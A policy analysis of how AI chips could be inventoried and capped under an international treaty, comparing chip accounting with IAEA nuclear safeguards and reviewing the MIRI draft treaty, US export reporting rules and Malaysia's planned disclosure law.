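Epoch AI's estimates show that it is much harder to establish who uses chips than who owns them. Its estimate for Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, ranges from about 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between the laboratory, cloud customers and its other products. An inspector with a perfect count of Google's chips wouldn't know this either. The range for SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is narrower, at 551,000 to 700,000. Before SpaceX bought it, xAI owned most of the chips it used.

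But the separation of chips and users can also help inspectors, because a government can gather chips in a few monitored buildings without taking away anyone's access to them. Scher and colleagues propose this for small clusters, whose owners would keep using them over the network, as cloud customers already do. This would not work for nuclear fuel, which has to be inside a reactor to power it.

Chips can also change purpose without changing hands. Switching nuclear material from peaceful to military use takes time and equipment. The fuel in most power reactors is too weakly enriched for a bomb, and a state would need months to turn it into weapon parts. During that time the material moves, passes through other machinery and changes composition. A chip needs only different software, so it can answer customers' questions in the morning and train a forbidden model in the afternoon. An inventory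 of chips would not show such a change in use. OpenAI, for example, devoted about half of its computing in 2025 to research and training, down from a larger share the year before, and the other half to running models for users.

The difference that most damages chip accounts is that a chip can be misused without leaving its rack. An inspector can infer a good deal from finding declared plutonium still in its container, because a state cannot make a bomb from plutonium that stays there. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, identify proving that a computation obeyed a rule as the central difficulty in checking AI regulation. They judge that states could already verify an agreement to share AI chips, within political limits, but could not yet verify rules on data-centre computations. They expect that five years of serious work could change this.

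### Do chips have a significant quantity?

The IAEA can define a significant quantity because a bomb requires a certain mass of material in one place. Eight kilograms of plutonium is enough whether a state diverts it in a day or over ten years, and four kilograms does not become eight if the state waits. Computation works differently, because a small cluster can do the same work as a large one if it runs for longer:

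operations = number of chips × speed × share of that speed achieved × time

Scher and colleagues used this relation to choose their limit of sixteen H100s. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, twice its speed on 16-bit numbers. In a real training run chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so the calculation assumes that they achieve 50 percent of that speed, which Scher and colleagues consider realistic but optimistic:

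16 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations per second

At that rate, 10²² operations take 7.3 days and 10²⁴ take two years. The draft would require approval and monitoring for training runs between these two thresholds and ban runs above 10²⁴.

Performing 10²⁴ operations takes about 11,700 H100-days. If the work divides among the chips without loss, that could mean 16 chips for two years, 130 for 90 days, 390 for a month or 11,700 for a single day. All four clusters are equally "significant", so a significant number of chips can be defined only for a given period. The IAEA sets its quantities and detection times separately, but for chips each would determine the other. An agency confident of finding any secret cluster within 90 days could tolerate undeclared clusters of up to about 130 H100s. If it needed two years, it could tolerate only 16.

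The problem is more obvious with large declared fleets. By the same arithmetic, OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025 could perform 10²⁴ operations in about ten minutes. No developer could spread one training run that evenly across so many sites, but even a hundred times longer would be less than a day. Once a company legally holds that much capacity, even an accurate inventory gives an inspector almost no evidence of whether it has crossed the threshold.

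#### The limit of sixteen

The covered chip cluster is an attempt to set a workable limit despite these difficulties. Besides the time that illegal training would take, Scher and colleagues considered who would be affected and what inspectors could find. Very few individuals own sixteen H100s, so the rule would mostly leave hobbyists alone. They think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search may become quite difficult below 100. A limit of sixteen is therefore already demanding for inspectors, and Scher and colleagues say it may have to fall to eight.

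The definition is meant to prevent owners from avoiding the limit by spreading chips out. Chips in different places still count as one cluster if they work together over a network, or if the links between their host machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total. The memory limit is 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of sixteen 80-gigabyte H100s. Memory may become the tighter limit for newer chips. Nvidia's H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory, so ten of them would exceed the memory limit.

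The draft has at least one gap that the two-year figure does not reflect. It sets a lower ceiling of 10²³ operations for further training of existing models, because many powerful models are freely available and people could improve them. An unmonitored cluster of the permitted size, sixteen H100s, could reach that ceiling in 73 days and then exceed it, even if every chip stayed where the rules allow it to be.

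Owners could also combine several small clusters. Ten sites with sixteen H100s each would reach 10²⁴ operations in 73 days if they worked together efficiently. The draft forbids this, but each site would look legal on its own, and nobody would be monitoring it. The problem is more serious the better training works over slow connections. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will be able to spread training across distant data centres with little loss, and conclude that verification would then have to reach small sites as well as large ones.

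#### What better algorithms do to the number

Any limit of this kind also weakens as algorithms improve. The table starts with a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train when a treaty begins, and applies the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite. The last column gives the number of H100s that would still need two years to train the model.

| Years after the start | Operations for the same capability | Time on 16 H100s | H100s that need two years |
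|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days | 0.2 |

After three years, then, the limit would have to be lower than one H100 to give the same protection. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model close to the frontier in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. After about fifteen months of progress at this rate, sixteen H100s could train a model to match it in a two-year training run.

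The rate is uncertain, and it describes a period when researchers were free to look for better methods. The draft would ban much of that research, partly to keep its thresholds useful. If delay posed a security risk, the head of the technical body could change a limit immediately for thirty days, after which the Executive Council would have to approve the change unanimously. If algorithms improved at close to their past rate, the council might have to reach such an agreement every year.

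The plutonium figure has been much more stable. Better weapon designs can reduce the amount a bomb needs, but only within limits set by physics. Weapons tests also showed how much plutonium is enough, and AI has no equivalent of those tests. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous system, so they chose a low threshold. Chips therefore have no significant quantity in the IAEA's sense. A government can still set a limit on chips, but it has to specify a period of use and a level of algorithmic skill, and revise the limit when either changes.

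### Does the nuclear analogy mislead?

Policymakers and AI company leaders have often discussed an "IAEA for AI", and critics have often rejected it. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) cites Horowitz (2024) for the view that the analogy is unworkable as a model for an AI regulator. It summarises the usual objections as differences in technology, enforceability and the role of states. The comparison above supports the technological objection. The IAEA controls a substance that is scarce, detectable and slow to convert, and it knows roughly how much is dangerous. Chip accounts will not provide the same assurance.

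Krawec replies that these rejections are too general, and examines 24 IAEA verification tools separately, assessing whether each is technically, institutionally and politically feasible for AI, and how soon. A shared database of public information scores well because researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Voluntary reporting by companies gets a middling score. The AI version of a physical inventory listing would be a confidential report of all the hardware in a data centre, including chips, memory, networking equipment and cooling systems. Krawec rates its feasibility as low because no central body has the power to demand such reports. Krawec takes no position on whether governments should create such a body.

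Baker makes the fuller case that nuclear procedures can be adapted. He accepts that nuclear verification offers no model for checking software, and that nuclear negotiators had already seen what the weapons could do, while some AI risks remain speculative. He draws on nuclear history for lessons in politics and method. He lists the main objections that states and companies might raise to inspections, such as lost secrets, cost and the lack of legal precedent, and looks for a nuclear agreement that overcame an equal or greater obstacle. Nearly all states have disclosed their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Under the New START treaty, inspectors could count the warheads on a missile through a soft cover that hid their design, which offers a precedent for inspecting data centres while protecting trade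 secrets.

Baker assumes that engineers will develop secure and affordable ways to check what chips have done without exposing private data, and that governments will set up a limited system early and expand it later. If the engineering fails, the precedents do not help much, because they concern access to buildings and objects. Baker did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy team, but he does not write on the company's behalf.

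Harack and colleagues conclude that agreements resembling earlier ones, such as those on transfers of civilian nuclear technology, are about as easy to verify for AI as their predecessors were, but that rules on what computers may calculate present a fundamentally new problem. The nuclear model is therefore a reasonable guide to registering and moving chips but a poor guide to judging their use. Critics of the analogy are mostly right about use, and its defenders about procedure, so they disagree less than they appear to.

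Baker and Scher and colleagues disagree about whether an AI verification system would have time to learn from its mistakes. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors, and states would then have regarded unannounced inspections as an intolerable intrusion. The agency gained stronger powers in stages, most quickly after it failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. Baker finds this history encouraging and recommends that AI verification also start small. But the nuclear system had time to recover from its failures, because the secret programmes it missed ended before they produced a weapon. Scher and colleagues borrow many of the same procedures, yet they believe that a single successful violation could be fatal. If they are right, nobody would be able to repair an AI verification system after a similar failure.

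## Periodic inventory reports for chips

A chip inventory report would list, item by item, what a holder has on one date, much as a nuclear plant's physical inventory listing describes every batch of material. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues specifies most of the report's contents. US export rules already require some of the same information, but at the time of sale, so the records show deliveries rather than the resulting stock.

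### What each entry would record

One entry could describe a single chip, or a whole server if all its chips are the same model. The example in the table is a server with eight H100s.

| Entry | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Nvidia H100, 80 gigabytes | Converts a count into computing power and memory |
| Quantity | 8 | Gives a total to compare with the books |
| Unique identifier | Eight serial numbers | Distinguishes one H100 from another |
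| Location | Building, hall and rack | Tells an inspector where to look |
| Owner | Company and its ultimate parent | Identifies who must answer for a missing chip |
| Interconnect | Speed of the links to other servers | Shows which chips form one cluster |
| Status | Installed, spare, broken or destroyed | Explains why a chip is idle or absent |

The draft treaty requires all of these except owner and status, but it requires identifiers only "where available". This exception weakens the most useful entry, because two governments need serial numbers to check whether the chips that left one building are the ones that arrived in another. Otherwise they can compare only totals.

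US export rules for two other products offer a precedent for stricter wording. The December 2025 version of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 743*, which covers special reports, required exporters to list serial numbers for high-performance computers going to certain countries and for some large unlicensed shipments of thermal imaging cameras.

The parties would still have to decide which piece of hardware the number identifies. A server keeps its serial number when a technician replaces one of its eight processors, so a register of servers would not show the replacement, but a register of individual processors would.

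The interconnect entry is needed because the draft's threshold applies to clusters. Two buildings in different towns that each hold 16 H100s are exempt, but connecting them with a link faster than 25 gigabits per second makes the chips one cluster of 32, which belongs in the register. A new link can therefore make an existing report inaccurate even if no chips have moved.

Status matters most for chips that nobody is using. If reports covered only installed chips, a company could keep a large unreported reserve in storage. The draft avoids this by counting chips in the same place as a cluster whether or not they are connected, so a warehouse with twenty boxed H100s would have to be in the register.

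### The first register and its updates

Under Article V of the MIRI draft, each state has 120 days after the treaty enters into force to find its covered chip clusters, move them into declared facilities and send a register to the Coalition Technical Body. The state must then send an updated register at least every 90 days.

The first deadline allows much more than the 30 days states have for their initial nuclear report, and they would need the time. A government usually knows where its reactors are, but it may have no list of companies with seventeen or more H100s. Scher and colleagues expect governments to search distributors' sales records, interview the technicians who build data centres, and require owners to come forward. They think authorities could locate large sites within days or weeks. Moving chips from small sites could take longer, because the declared facilities may not have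 room for them.

They also consider setting the deadlines by size. Data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents would have ten days, and those with more than 10,000 would have another thirty days. Inspectors could then start with the sites that matter most and are easiest to find. But owners of smaller clusters, which are already the hardest to find, would have several more weeks to hide their chips.

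Under Article V, a broken, defective or surplus chip counts as a working one until the technical body has arranged certification of its destruction. Officials must oversee the destruction, the body must have approved the method, and a certificate goes on file. Nobody may salvage or resell components without permission. If owners could write off failed chips without certified destruction, "broken" would be the easiest false entry to make, because an outsider reading the register cannot tell a broken chip from a working one.

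If 2.5 to 5 million H100-equivalents left service each year, the rule would require officials to certify the destruction of roughly 7,000 to 14,000 every day. They could destroy chips in batches, but owners would have to store and account for retired chips until the next batch. Repairs would also take longer, because the draft requires notice and approval for transfers, including returning a faulty chip to its manufacturer.

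Each update is a new list of what the state has. Article V does not require a statement reconciling that list with the previous one, of the kind nuclear operators have to provide in the material balance report. The technical body would have the necessary figures, because it approves transfers and receives destruction certificates, but the article does not specify who would reconcile the lists.

### A worked balance

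Suppose a company starts the quarter with 100,000 chips. It receives 20,000, ships 5,000 to another site and has 1,000 destroyed under supervision. Its books should then show:

closing stock = opening stock + receipts − shipments − certified destructions

100,000 + 20,000 − 5,000 − 1,000 = 114,000

The staff scan every chip in the building and find 113,700. When they compare the scan with the inventory records, 300 serial numbers in the records have no matching chip.

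The gap of 300 chips is about 0.26 percent of the stock. At a plutonium reprocessing plant, a discrepancy of that relative size would be well within the expected measurement error, so the operator could not tell whether any material was missing. Measurement error cannot explain the gap in the data centre, because chips, like fuel assemblies in a pool, are counted individually. Either the records are wrong, the scan missed some chips, or the 300 chips are somewhere else.

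The company can trace each of the 300 missing chips separately. The last register lists the rack that held the chip, and maintenance records may show that a technician removed it. The manufacturer can check whether the chip came back for repair, and the authority can search other holders' reports for its serial number. If 280 turn up in a repair workshop, the company has 20 left to find. Material unaccounted for (MUF) at a nuclear plant seldom shrinks this way, because much of it was never a real loss.

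The company's chip count can match its books even if some registered chips are gone. For example, the company could secretly sell 300 registered H100s and replace them with 300 smuggled ones. The count would still be 114,000, but the lists would differ by 600 entries: 300 registered chips missing and 300 unregistered chips present. The authority therefore has to compare the lists in both directions, and it can't detect the exchange if the register has no serial numbers.

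Under Article V, the company also could not account for the gap by saying that staff had thrown 300 dead chips into a skip. Without a destruction certificate, those chips would stay on its books as working chips. The rule is strict because anyone who had sold the chips could give the same explanation.

Three hundred chips may be a tiny fraction of this company's stock, but at the speed the draft assumes, 300 H100s would perform 10²⁴ operations, its limit for a training run, in 39 days. They would reach the lower limit for further training of existing models in about four days. The authority would have to judge the gap by how much computing the missing chips could do together, so a large company could not claim a larger allowance merely because it owned more chips.

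A new chip authority would need to know how many chips honest companies lose track of through clerical mistakes. Unlike the IAEA, it would have no operating experience to draw on, so in its first year or two it would probably investigate many discrepancies caused only by bad paperwork.

### Who should file the report

Manufacturers are the easiest group to supervise because there are few of them. They know which models they make and how many, and they could supply the serial numbers that every later record would start from. But they no longer know where a chip is once it has passed through an assembler and perhaps a reseller. A seller knows the next buyer, but that buyer may also be an intermediary.

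Only people at the data centre can check what is in its racks and whether it works, but the building's operator may know little about the chips. In colocation, a company rents space and power and installs its own servers. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research in Malaysia, says in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) that such operators may have limited knowledge of who ultimately uses the computing capacity. Most also have confidentiality agreements with their clients. A law that required only the operator to report would therefore produce incomplete entries, so the company that owns the chips should share the duty.

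In the MIRI draft, as in nuclear safeguards, the state is responsible for what reaches the international body. The state can compel companies to answer and punish them if they lie, but it would need domestic legislation to do so. Scher and colleagues point to the 1998 US law that, with Commerce Department regulations, made American companies comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention. However, the state may itself want to hide chips. If every company report passes through one ministry, that ministry can delete the same chips from all of them.

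The best basis for an inventory is a report from the data centre and its tenants, matched against a separate list from the manufacturer. If Nvidia records 20,000 chips sold for delivery to a site and the site reports 19,000, someone has to explain the other 1,000. The comparison is most useful if the manufacturer is in another country and its list reaches the international body without passing through the recipient's government. The comparison would not expose a site that neither the manufacturer nor the owner had reported.

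### How often

The draft's 90-day interval is long for a growing industry. If the world's stock continued to grow 3.3-fold a year, it would increase by about a third between two updates. Just before each update, around a quarter of all chips would be too new to appear in the register. With monthly updates, the share would be about 9 percent. Under the draft, the technical body should learn about new chips from transfer notices long before the next register, so the register mainly serves to catch errors and changes that do not involve a shipment, such as a new connection between two distant buildings.

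Shorter intervals also limit what someone can do with missing chips before the next count. If 300 H100s disappear the day after a count, they can perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, more than twice the draft's limit. In 30 days they can perform about 0.8 × 10²⁴, just below the limit. But no realistic reporting interval is short enough to keep the same chips under the lower limit, which they would pass within the first week.

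Nuclear operators report changes monthly and take a full physical inventory less often, and chip owners could do the same. Software can easily read the identifiers of running chips, so an operator could update its records of those chips every day. Spare and broken chips can't be read over a network and have to be scanned by hand, so a full count every quarter would be much more work than an automated count of running chips.

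### What a threshold leaves out

A reporting threshold keeps small owners out of the system. The MIRI draft's definition of a covered chip cluster exempts clusters of up to sixteen H100s. Nuclear safeguards also exempt small quantities, but they cap the total at one kilogram of plutonium per state, while the MIRI draft does not limit the number of exempt clusters. A thousand unconnected sites with sixteen H100s each would hold 16,000 chips, and none would appear in the register.

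The threshold also lets chips drop out of the accounts legally. If the company in the worked example shipped its 5,000 chips to 313 buyers, in lots of no more than sixteen, all of them would leave the register, though the company's own balance would still be correct. To keep track of them, the authority would need the sender to name every recipient, including those below the threshold.

The draft by Scher and colleagues forbids owners from splitting or rotating chips to avoid the threshold, and asks states to make "reasonable efforts" to notice when small lots are combined. Scher and colleagues considered registering every chip and sale but decided against it, partly because they expect few loose chips to remain once states have registered the clusters. That expectation is plausible for large processors such as the H100, which companies mostly buy in servers of eight. It is less convincing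 for gaming processors, and the draft's definition of an AI chip may include hardware that owners can repurpose for AI.

### Reports that US law already requires

US export rules contain several reporting duties that apply or could apply to AI chips. The first three rows of the table follow the text of Part 743 as of December 2025, and the last row is new.

| Report | Filed by | Interval | What it covers | Serial numbers |
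|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar report | Exporter | Six months | Certain exports of sensitive goods without an individual licence | No |
| Foundry report | Chip factory | Three months | Advanced chips made for certain designers | No |
| Computer report | Exporter | By the end of the month after export | High-performance computers for certain countries | Yes |
| Remote-access rule report | Exporter | One month | AI chips for US-owned users in five countries | Not among the required entries |

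The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that coordinate their controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses. Under the US reporting rules for the arrangement, exporters report by 1 August and 1 February on the previous half-year. They give only each product's control number, the number of units and the country of final destination. They don't have to report sales to other member states, or goods that a foreign buyer later sends on to a third country. The rules cover only items on a "Sensitive List", so AI chips are reported only if their type is on that list. An export on 1 January may not reach the government's files until 1 August, seven months later. The reports are too late and too vague to be of much use to an inspector.

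Foundry reports are collected much closer to the point of production. Every three months, a foundry that makes advanced chips for certain designers must report each designer's name, the products and the quantity sold. It also submits a form recording its check of the customer. Foundries may leave out designers that BIS has separately approved, so the reports serve to screen less familiar customers and cannot be added up to give world output.

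For some conventional weapons, BIS takes export figures from the electronic declarations that exporters already file for customs, so they don't have to submit a separate report. It could also use these declarations to check exporters' reports on chips, at least for chips shipped from the United States. Many AI chips are never shipped from there, because they go from factories in Taiwan to assemblers and data centres elsewhere in Asia.

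#### The abandoned cluster reports

In September 2024, BIS proposed a reporting requirement closer to an inventory. US companies would have reported every quarter on very large training runs and on computing clusters they owned or planned to acquire. A cluster would have qualified if it had fast internal networking and a theoretical speed above 10²⁰ operations per second. That is about 50,000 H100s at their 8-bit speed, or 100,000 at their 16-bit speed, so the threshold was at least 3,000 times the MIRI draft's.

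Unlike an export report, the proposed report would have covered chips inside the United States and recorded who possessed them, but only at the largest sites. The proposal depended on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule.

### The November 2026 rule

The monthly report in the last row of the table comes from the remote-access rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security sees an unacceptable risk that chips will be diverted. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries. No licence is necessary if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, provided that BIS receives a report each month. (The same rule formally repealed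 the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025.)

According to National Law Review, the report is due on the first business day of the following month. It must name the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents, the destination and any further end users. It also gives the product name, stock number and control number, the TPP, the quantity and the date. A delivery on 1 March should therefore be reported to BIS by early April, whereas a nuclear inventory change on the same day may not be reported to the IAEA until 30 April.

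Law firms disagree about who has to file the reports. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) states that US-headquartered recipients must report. Morrison Foerster assigns the duty to the exporter, or to whoever later re-exports or transfers the chips, and A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) also names the exporter. Their reading is more likely to be correct, because the new section is part of reporting rules that define "you" as the exporter. This matters for an inventory because an exporter usually knows only what it delivered, while a recipient could report what it still has.

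Reporting is a condition of the exemption, so a company that stops filing needs a licence for its next shipment. BIS can therefore enforce the reporting requirement without sending inspectors abroad. Tying reports to the exemption also means they cover a fairly trusted group, since buyers without a US parent must get a licence instead.

#### When the customer changes

The rule's other main provision is the worldwide licence requirement for remote access above 12,000,000 TPP. It covers customers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

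Suppose a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, rents 1,000 H100s to a German company, and a Chinese company takes over the same machines when the lease ends. The chips don't move, but the new customer is receiving 15.8 million TPP, and the rule treats the change as a new transfer. The data centre's owner or operator must get a licence, even if it had no part in the original export. If the Chinese company rented only 700 H100s, its 11.1 million TPP would be below the threshold. If it rented 700 at each of two sites that worked as one system, the total would exceed the threshold, because the rule adds up capacity across "linked data centres".

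Operators that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". A&O Shearman notes that the provision does not define a "significant volume" of computing, although the 12,000,000 TPP threshold is the obvious reading.

A data centre can avoid the licence requirement if it provides computing only for commercial recommender systems, which rank products or videos for users of a shop or social network. The systems must do nothing else, and any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software falls outside the definition. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the exemption also depends on an online report to BIS. This report states how the chips are used, which cannot be confirmed by counting them.

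Exporters must also obtain information about how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether Chinese companies own or control any of them. Holland & Knight and Katten write that if the data centre refuses to provide it, the law will presume the exporter knows of a forbidden use. National Law Review and A&O Shearman describe a refusal as a warning sign that the exporter must resolve before shipping. On either reading, exporters will collect a good deal of information about who uses chips abroad, but the rule does not require them to report it regularly, so most of it will stay in their files unless BIS asks for it.

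### Malaysia's planned disclosure law

The country where the chips are located can ask for more than an exporter's government can, because it has authority over the data centres. Malaysia is planning to do so. On 12 November 2026 its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, described a law to monitor data-centre operations and chip use, as Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reported. Operators would have to disclose, among other things, their electricity consumption and the number of GPUs they import. (GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the usual name for Nvidia's and AMD's AI chips.)

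The minister later limited the duty to GPUs under US export control, according to The Straits Times. The register would therefore omit any Chinese-designed accelerators outside those controls, although they can do the same kind of work. His ministry did not yet have details of the operators' Chinese customers and planned to collect them under the new rules. Another ministry is drafting the bill and expects to present it to Parliament in 2027 if the government approves.

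In July 2025, Malaysia introduced requirements for the export, transit and transshipment of high-performance AI chips of US origin, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). A disclosure law would add information about where chips stay.

An import count alone would still miss re-exports, which worry the government. Johari said that some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs and later re-exported them, according to the news agency Bernama as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). A company that imported 2,000 chips and sent 1,500 abroad could truthfully report 2,000 imports, although only 500 of them remained in Malaysia. Its low electricity use might raise suspicion, but power consumption is a poor guide to the exact number of chips.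 The minister had not said whether operators would have to provide models and serial numbers, or whether officials would visit the sites. If the final law required operators to report how many chips they had on a given date, with serial numbers, Malaysia would have much of what an inventory needs.

### How far sales reports are from an inventory

Suppose that, a year after the US rule took effect, exporters have reported delivering 50,000 chips to one American company's sites in Malaysia, but an inspector counts 52,000. The difference could be due to smuggling, or the company could have had 10,000 chips before the reports began and moved 8,000 to Japan since then. BIS could not tell from its monthly reports which explanation was right, because they omit opening stock and scrapped chips, and a shipment to a country outside the group of five may not require a monthly report.

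BIS would need to add an opening count, serial numbers, a record of chips that leave or go out of service, and a regular closing count. Serial numbers are the easiest addition, since exporters already had to provide them for other equipment. The opening and closing counts would have to come from recipients. BIS has unusual leverage over these recipients because they are American companies that benefit from an exemption. It could make a yearly count by serial number another condition for keeping that exemption, without negotiating a treaty or asking Malaysia to pass a law.

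Such a change would produce real inventories for US-owned sites in five countries. It would not cover chips that stay in the United States, because a sale from Nvidia to a data centre in Texas is not an export and needs no export report. The government would need a different legal basis to count those chips, as it did for the cluster reports it proposed in 2024.

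## Ceilings on stocks, production and exports

A company can file accurate inventory reports while its stock doubles every nine months. A ceiling gives the authority a number to compare with those reports. Governments have limited four quantities: the stock held at one time, the amount made in a year, the amount exported to one destination, and an amount defined relative to something else, such as past use. The table gives an example of each, with the nearest equivalent for chips.

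| Limit on | Working precedent | Chip version |
|---|---|---|
| Stock | 300 kg of enriched uranium in Iran | 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites (MIRI draft) |
| Yearly production | One tonne of the most dangerous chemicals per state | Production cap (MIRI draft) |
| Exports to one destination | 1.68 million Japanese cars a year to the United States | Country allocations (AI Diffusion Rule) |
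| Amount relative to another quantity | Half of 1986 consumption of ozone-depleting gases | Half of US shipments of the same chip (January 2026 rule) |

### Precedents and their records

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed to hold no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, at no more than 3.67 percent uranium-235. That much gas contains 202.8 kg of uranium, including about 7.4 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA's significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235, so the whole stock could not have supplied one bomb. Iran sent about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia to get under the limit, and stayed under it until July 2019, fourteen months after the United States left the deal. Because inspectors were measuring the stock against a fixed limit, the IAEA could confirm the breach on the day Iran announced it. But the limit could not make Iran return to compliance,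 and by June 2025 the IAEA put the stock at nearly 9,900 kg of uranium, almost fifty times the limit.

New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, also capped stocks. Each side could have 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads counted on them, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Both governments met the limits by the deadline of February 2018. In September 2022 Russia declared 1,549 warheads. The treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, although a bomber can carry many more. It also did not limit warheads in storage, so either side could have added them to its existing missiles fairly quickly. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, though it promised to stay within its limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor.

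The Chemical Weapons Convention allows each member state small amounts of the most dangerous chemicals, such as sarin, for research, medicine and testing protective equipment. A state may hold no more than one tonne of these "Schedule 1" chemicals at any time, and may acquire no more than one tonne in a year. The stock limit prevents a state from saving up a tonne every year, and the yearly limit prevents it from using up a tonne and making another within the year. Most production must take place at a single small facility whose reaction vessels hold no more than 100 litres each, which restricts how fast a state could exceed the limits.

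The limit on declared chemicals does not reveal undeclared ones. Syria joined the convention in 2013, and investigators from the convention's inspection agency later concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin in March 2017.

The best-known precedent for a ceiling on exports to a single destination is Japan's 1981 agreement to limit car exports to the United States to 1.68 million a year. Japanese companies stayed within the limit but sold larger, more expensive cars and built factories in the United States. A limit on the number of chips would similarly encourage exporters to sell the fastest model allowed.

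The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, limits each state's consumption of ozone-depleting gases. It defines consumption as:

consumption = production + imports − exports

The Montreal Protocol weights each gas by how much ozone it destroys, much as US rules weight chips by TPP. It originally required industrialised states to halve their consumption of the main gases from the 1986 level by about 1998, and gave developing countries with low consumption an extra ten years. The members later tightened these targets to a near-complete phase-out, and the world has eliminated about 99 percent of the controlled gases. Scientists also detected a serious violation, reporting in 2018 that emissions of the banned gas CFC-11 were rising. A later study traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the discovery. The scientists could check national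 reports against atmospheric measurements, but there is no comparable measurement for chips.

The same formula would work for chips. A country that makes no chips, imports 500,000 and re-exports 100,000 adds 400,000 to its stock, before subtracting any it scraps. A limit on imports alone would count all 500,000. From 1993 the protocol stopped members from subtracting exports to non-members, because a member could otherwise use those exports to offset its own production. A coalition that limited chips would probably need the same exception.

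### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States came close to setting chip ceilings for most of the world in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The rule divided countries into three groups, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*. Nineteen low-risk destinations, including the United States, could obtain advanced chips almost freely, while twenty-five embargoed destinations, including China, could obtain almost none. All other countries could buy chips up to a limit.

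The Bureau of Industry and Security stated these country allocations for 2025 to 2027 in TPP and created an online dashboard for them. The White House announcement put each allocation at the equivalent of 50,000 advanced GPUs, or roughly 790 million TPP if the chips are H100s. India and Iceland, both in the middle group, had the same allocation despite the enormous difference in their populations. Data centres that met security conditions could apply for a separate status that allowed them to receive more.

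Smaller buyers had a separate allowance. According to PolicyRisk's *Government Now Controls Who Gets the Smart Robot Brains* (2025), exporters could send any one recipient up to 26,900,000 TPP per calendar year, equal to 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The limit applied to the recipient's purchases from all exporters combined. Because an exporter normally knows only its own sales, the recipient had to certify its eligibility before shipment and could not buy through distributors.

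The White House announcement stated that these small orders would not count against the country's allocation. Ten companies could therefore have each bought 1,700 H100s a year from 2025 through 2027, or 51,000 in total, and matched their country's entire allocation without using any of it. To make a national ceiling hold, a government has to count small purchases or limit their total.

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Some large technology companies had complained that the rule would hurt American business without improving security, while some AI companies supported it. The rule remained in the regulations for eighteen months, until the November 2026 rule on remote access repealed it, including the yearly allowance, according to Holland & Knight. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access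 to US AI Chips Abroad* quotes the new rule's statement that the old one "has never been enforced", so there is no record of whether officials could have kept a running total for more than a hundred countries. The new rule's 12 million TPP trigger limits the computing that Chinese customers can use without a licence, but it does not cap any country's stock.

In early 2026 the Commerce Department tried a different structure, in which larger purchases would bring stricter conditions. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* describes a draft that offered faster approval for shipments of up to 1,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Buyers of larger quantities would have had to disclose how they used their facilities and accept inspections by US officials. An organisation with 200,000 or more chips in one country would also have had to obtain assurances from its government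 and invest in American AI infrastructure. Buyers that accepted these conditions could have kept growing. The department withdrew the draft within weeks.

### Half of US shipments: the January 2026 rule

The current US limit on sales to China is a ratio. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule of 15 January 2026, exports of an H200-class chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers have received for use in the United States. The rule's introduction compares shipments, but its binding text compares total TPP, counted from the chip's first commercial sale in the United States to the date of the licence application. The two methods give the same percentage for a single model, because every unit has the same TPP, but could give different percentages if several models were combined.

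Applicants must supply the US sales figure, and the bureau can check it. The rule does not explain how officials would combine applications from several sellers of the same chip, which they would need to do to enforce a common limit.

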